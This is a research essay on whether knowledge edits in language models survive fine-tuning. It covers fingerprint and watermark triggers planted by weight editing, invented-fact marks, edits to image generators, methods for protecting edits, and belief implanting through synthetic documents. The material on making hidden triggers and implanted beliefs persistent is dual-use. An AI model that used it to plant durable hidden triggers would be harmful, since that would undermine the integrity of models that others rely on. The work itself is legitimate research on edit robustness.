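One version of the FPEdit method changes how the editor finds the value vector. AlphaEdit makes the new answer more probable by minimising −log p, where p is the answer's probability. FPEdit adds a term that pushes down every other token:

−log p + λ(sum of log q over all other tokens).

Here q is the probability of another token, and λ is 0.1. To see what the extra term does, consider the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of the objective with respect to this logit is

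−(1 − p) − λ(V − 1)p,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. As p approaches 1, the left-hand part disappears, so AlphaEdit has little reason to continue. The part with λ does not disappear. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, it approaches −3,200. Gradient descent will therefore keep widening the answer's lead until something else stops it, such as a limit on the number of steps.

This addresses a weakness in ordinary edits. An edit can give its answer a probability of 99% and still leave related words as the most likely alternatives. For the trigger "MODEL CONFERENCE", with the answer ICLR, AlphaEdit left "Ne", the start of "NeurIPS" (a rival conference), among the five most likely tokens. After FPEdit, the alternatives included punctuation marks instead. *FPEdit* argues that fine-tuning easily amplifies related alternatives. That would fit the Windows Mobile example, in which Intel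 and Nokia overtook Apple.

The clearest gain was in Llama 3, where survival after full fine-tuning rose from 71.7% to 100%. Suppression may not account for the whole gain, because FPEdit also computes the key and value from the bare trigger, whereas AlphaEdit normally averages a key over several random openings. A cleaner test would add the suppression term to AlphaEdit and change nothing else. It should also use factual edits, because a very large lead could spill over to neighbouring facts, and a secret trigger has few neighbours that matter.

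### Marks built from CounterFact prompts

In *PREE*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested marks that are closer to ordinary edits. They took 100 CounterFact prompts about places and put a reference to an invented scholarly source in front of each, such as "As evidenced by Florentine Guild Manuscripts restored by Renaissance scholars". They then used AlphaEdit to make the model answer these prompts with "Virendale", a place that doesn't exist. Without the prefix, the model should still give its original answer.

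For each prompt, they selected the prefix that best preserved the prompt's meaning and read most fluently. They compared these prefixes with random ones, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on four datasets:

| Model | Prefixes | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Selected | 92% | 51–64% |
| Llama 3 | Random | 75% | 25–42% |
| Qwen2.5 | Selected | 98% | 97–98% |
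| Qwen2.5 | Random | 69% | 31–57% |

The selected prefixes helped edits survive fine-tuning as well as helping to insert them. In Llama 3, the average score after fine-tuning was 61% of the score before it with selected prefixes and 41% with random ones. In Qwen2.5, the figures were 99% and 55%. The random condition may have used different facts, so the choice of prefix might not explain the whole gap.

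The difference between the two models is harder to explain. They had the same editor, prompts and fine-tuning data, yet Qwen2.5 kept almost all of its edits and Llama 3 lost more than a third. Yue and colleagues also used Llama 3 to judge the meaning and fluency of the prefixes, which should have favoured Llama 3 if it favoured either model.

### Watermarks and merged models

*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides a watermark in a model's answers to mathematical questions. In a typical question, the model must give five integer solutions to an inequality that has 89. There are about five billion ways to choose and order five of these, so one exact answer can encode 32 bits. Li and colleagues edited a single middle layer with a modified AlphaEdit and used four questions for a 128-bit watermark. With five watermarks per model, there were 20 answers to test.

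They then trained the models with LoRA on 2,000 web texts. After three epochs, four of the five models still gave more than 90% of the answers, but Qwen-7B declined noticeably. A model is very unlikely to reproduce five numbers in the right order by chance, so this is strong evidence that the edits survived. However, the training was short compared with the instruction tuning in *FPEdit*.

Li and colleagues also tried to erase the watermarks with more edits. Up to 50 CounterFact edits to the same layer removed at most one of the 20 answers in any model. Writing a new watermark with similar questions left only 3% to 40% of the original answers. Even when the new questions put the same words in a different order, 4% to 74% survived. The algebra of keys predicts this pattern. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with fine-tuning in place of the later edits.

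In *EditMF*, the marks are invented facts about who is the main character of an invented novel. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EditMF*, list fine-tuning among the ways a thief might try to remove them, but their main experiments test model merging and defensive instructions instead. The merging test is still useful here. It averages the weights of the edited model with those of its unedited counterpart, and with a share a for the edited model the result is

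aŴ + (1 − a)W = W + a(Ŵ − W).

Merging therefore keeps a fraction, *a*, of the edit's change to the weights. When it kept 90% of the change, an average of 87% of the marks still worked across six models, but when it kept half, none worked in any of the models. By contrast, 70% to 100% of the marks taught by full fine-tuning survived when half the change was kept, depending on the method.

The fragile marks may have been barely strong enough to work because the editor stopped once an answer's probability passed a set threshold. Later fine-tuning that halved the signal from such an edit would probably erase the edit too. Wu and colleagues report that all the marks worked perfectly before merging, so a perfect score after editing doesn't measure how much weakening an edit can tolerate.

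### Why do marks outlast factual edits?

The number of edits may explain why some last longer than others. FPEdit writes ten pairs and EditMark writes four, while Cheng and colleagues made at least 100 edits in each model. Edits are less likely to interfere with one another when there are only a few.

However, the evidence doesn't show that edits consistently survive better or worse as their number grows. Yue and colleagues also wrote 250 and 500 marks into their models. In Qwen2.5, average success after fine-tuning was 98% with 100 marks, 66% with 250 and 94% with 500. In Llama 3, it was 57% with both 100 and 250, then 91% with 500. All the marks had the same answer, so adding more may have reinforced the others, which wouldn't happen with separate facts.

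Exact triggers probably explain little. A fingerprint only has to work for its exact trigger, but a factual edit's efficacy score also uses the exact prompt used to make the edit. Computing the key without random openings might help, because the key then matches the test prompt more closely. *FPEdit* doesn't test the effect of this choice separately.

Another possibility is that a mark lasts because it has no strong earlier answer to displace. A model has no settled response to "CELEBRITY ANALOGY", while a CounterFact edit usually has to replace a well-learned answer. But Wen and Zhang found that the original answer seldom returned when an edit faded, so competition from the old answer is not usually the cause. Many zsRE edits also have no firm answer to displace, yet they can fade badly. And Qwen2.5 kept nearly all of the marks that Yue and colleagues built from CounterFact prompts, even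 though it presumably had earlier answers to those prompts, at least without the prefix.

The type of fine-tuning data could also matter, since Cheng and colleagues mainly used commonsense questions while the fingerprint studies used instructions. However, Wen and Zhang's instruction tuning erased most of ROME's edits in Llama 3, so instruction data isn't always harmless to edits.

The similarity between the new data and the edited prompts may matter more. A short phrase in capital letters has little in common with most instruction data, so its key may overlap only slightly with the keys that training uses. EditMark's contrast between unrelated edits and similar questions supports this explanation. Measuring the overlap would require only the edited model and a sample of the training text.

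Finally, the fingerprinting researchers chose pairs that were easy to insert, which probably favoured strong edits. Tests on CounterFact don't select facts this way. Cheng and colleagues found that edits that survived had shifted the hidden state more than those that did not, so selection alone could raise the survival rate.

None of the studies separates these causes. An experiment could do so by writing ten fingerprints and ten CounterFact edits into separate copies of Llama 2 with identical AlphaEdit settings. Half the copies would then receive instruction tuning and half would train on commonsense questions, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Repeating the experiment with 100 edits of each kind would show whether the number of edits matters. If the fingerprints still outlasted the factual edits under every condition, the advantage would have to come from the pairs themselves.

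### Edits to image generators

The editor also seemed to matter in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), in which He, Liu and colleagues edited models that generate images from text. They used ReFACT to change what a phrase depicts, for example so that "lime" produces a lemon. They used UCE (Unified Concept Editing) to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of professions and to remove unsafe content. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,220 images in the style of the manga *Naruto*, or with DreamBooth, which teaches a model one object or pet from three to five pictures.

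They conclude that edits generally fail to persist, that UCE's edits last best, and that DoRA removes the most. They also found full fine-tuning more destructive than LoRA or DreamBooth. But in their results for gender balance, the score for six professions changed by the same average amount, 0.115, after full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, and by 0.057 after DreamBooth.

The meaning of this score is uncertain. He and colleagues define it as the distance from an equal split, so zero would be ideal, but the edited model scored 0.50 for CEOs and 0.52 for farmers. These numbers make more sense as the share of one gender, with 0.5 as perfect balance. On that reading, editing cut the average imbalance from 0.29 to 0.05. The fine-tuned-only models then allow an estimate of how much of this improvement survived:

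| Later training | Improvement that survived |
|---|---|
| DoRA | 46% |
| Full fine-tuning | 58% |
| LoRA | 64% |
| DreamBooth | 77% |

This order supports their ranking, but the differences are small for a sample of 30 images per profession. Two batches of 30 from the same balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance, so an average change of 0.115 is weak evidence that fine-tuning had any effect.

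DoRA's top ranking may also be due to its optimiser, Prodigy, rather than to DoRA itself. The researchers note that Prodigy's learning rate keeps rising during training, and that this may have made DoRA more likely to override edits.

UCE's advantage over ReFACT is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers gave the two editors different tasks. The editors also change different parts of the model. ReFACT edits the text encoder, the only part that LoRA and DoRA trained. UCE edits the layers through which the image generator receives the encoder's output, and its edits may have lasted because fine-tuning didn't change those layers. Fine-tuning those layers instead of the text encoder would test this.

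### Making the edit itself sturdier

An editing method can be designed to build some margin against later damage into each edit. The suppression term in *FPEdit* does this by increasing the edited answer's lead over other answers, and is one of the few such methods that researchers have tested under later fine-tuning.

EditMark instead prepares the edit for shifted keys. Part of its update comes from keys with random noise added, so that the matrix learns to return the right value for slightly wrong keys as well. If the noise ε has variance σ² in each dimension, the average squared error for one key k with value v is

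‖Ŵk − v‖² + σ²‖Ŵ‖².

The right-hand term, which comes from the noise, favours a matrix with smaller entries, whose output changes less when a key shifts. This makes sense because ROME and AlphaEdit can be very sensitive to shifts in rarely used directions. Li and colleagues found that the noise helped watermarks survive random changes to the weights and pruning, which deletes small weights. They didn't compare watermarks with and without the noise under fine-tuning, so its value there is unproven. Real fine-tuning may also shift keys in consistent directions, which random noise represents poorly.

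### Protecting edits during later training

Someone who has a list of the edits can also change the fine-tuning. Freezing layers is the option with the most direct evidence, and a softer version would penalise changes to the edited layers. If E is the change that fine-tuning makes to an edited matrix, the training loss gains a term

μ‖E‖²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. A large μ amounts to freezing the matrix and would share the limits of freezing. A narrower penalty, μ‖Ek∗‖², would resist only those changes that alter the output for an edited key k∗. It would leave the rest of the matrix free to learn.

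Projection turns this penalty into an exact rule. Let the columns of K be the keys of all the edits, and suppose that none of them is a combination of the others. After each update, the trainer would replace E with

E(I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ).

The matrix in brackets sends every edited key to zero, so fine-tuning cannot change what the edited layer returns for those keys. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* uses a similar idea to protect earlier tasks. With Adam, the projection has to come after the optimiser rescales the gradient.

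A small number of edits would restrict fine-tuning very little. A feed-forward output matrix in Llama 2 takes keys with 11,008 dimensions, so 100 edits would block fewer than 1% of the possible directions. But 10,000 edits could block 91% of them. In GPT-2 XL, where the keys have only 6,400 dimensions, 10,000 edits could block every direction and prevent fine-tuning from changing that matrix at all.

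Projection protects the edit only while the subject still produces the same key and the later layers still respond to the value in the same way. Wen and Zhang's edits faded even when fine-tuning changed only layers above the edited one, and projection in the edited layer would have made no difference in that case.

Replay avoids this limitation by training on the edited facts along with the new data. The loss then depends on the model's final answers about those facts, so gradient descent can correct damage wherever it occurs in the model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that when facts are taught by ordinary training, replaying a tenth of them helps a model keep the rest. It is unknown whether replaying a few edits would help preserve the others, because edits computed by a formula may not share the features that let replaying one taught fact help preserve another.

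Replaying every edit would often add little to the fine-tuning data. A hundred edits add only 1% to a dataset of 10,000 instructions. The fine-tuned model might then answer correctly because it had relearned the facts, not because the edits survived. This hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers, but researchers could tell the two apart by testing the model on edits left out of the replay.

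A trainer could also use prompts about the edited facts and penalise any difference between the edited model's predictions and those of the model in training. Unlike plain replay, this would preserve the edited model's behaviour on neighbouring facts if some prompts covered them, but it would also preserve the edit's mistakes.

### Facts taught through synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a new fact through many documents instead of a closed formula. A language model writes varied texts that treat the fact as true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) compared this approach with prompting and with direct edits to the weights. It tested whether a model used the fact in related reasoning, held to it when challenged, and represented it internally in a way that resembled a genuine belief. Models trained on synthetic documents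 often passed these tests, while prompting and direct edits did not implant facts deeply. Even with synthetic documents, facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

These tests measure how a model uses a fact and whether it still gives it when challenged, not whether the fact survives further training. A deeply held fact may not last longer. O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching a fact through varied examples had no clear effect on whether it survived training on later facts, although that training was unlike ordinary fine-tuning. A direct comparison would implant the same facts with AlphaEdit and with synthetic documents, match the two methods' initial success, and give both models the same instruction tuning.

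### Editing after fine-tuning

A developer who controls both the fine-tuning and the editing can avoid much of the problem by editing last. If the model already contains edits, the developer can test them after fine-tuning and redo the ones that failed. He et al. recommend this for image generators, particularly for edits that reduce bias or block unsafe content.

Making a few edits takes little computing time. *FPEdit* reports that ten pairs take under two minutes in Llama 2, and Yue and colleagues needed about 43 minutes for 100 facts, not counting the time to prepare AlphaEdit's projection matrix. Neither set of edits changed a model's average score on about twenty benchmarks by more than 0.2 percentage points. The tested models had not yet been fine-tuned for a new task, so these results don't show whether re-editing would harm a newly learned skill.

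Before re-editing, the developer should also recompute the statistics that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other facts, because fine-tuning changes the keys that reach the edited layers. MEND's auxiliary networks may need retraining as well. Locate-then-edit formulas correct only the difference between the desired value and the matrix's current output, so an edit that has partly survived should need a smaller correction than a new one.

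None of this helps a developer who publishes a model and has no control over later versions. Other people will fine-tune it without knowing which facts were edited, and they have no reason to replay those facts or repair them afterwards. The correction will last only if the original edit can survive their fine-tuning.
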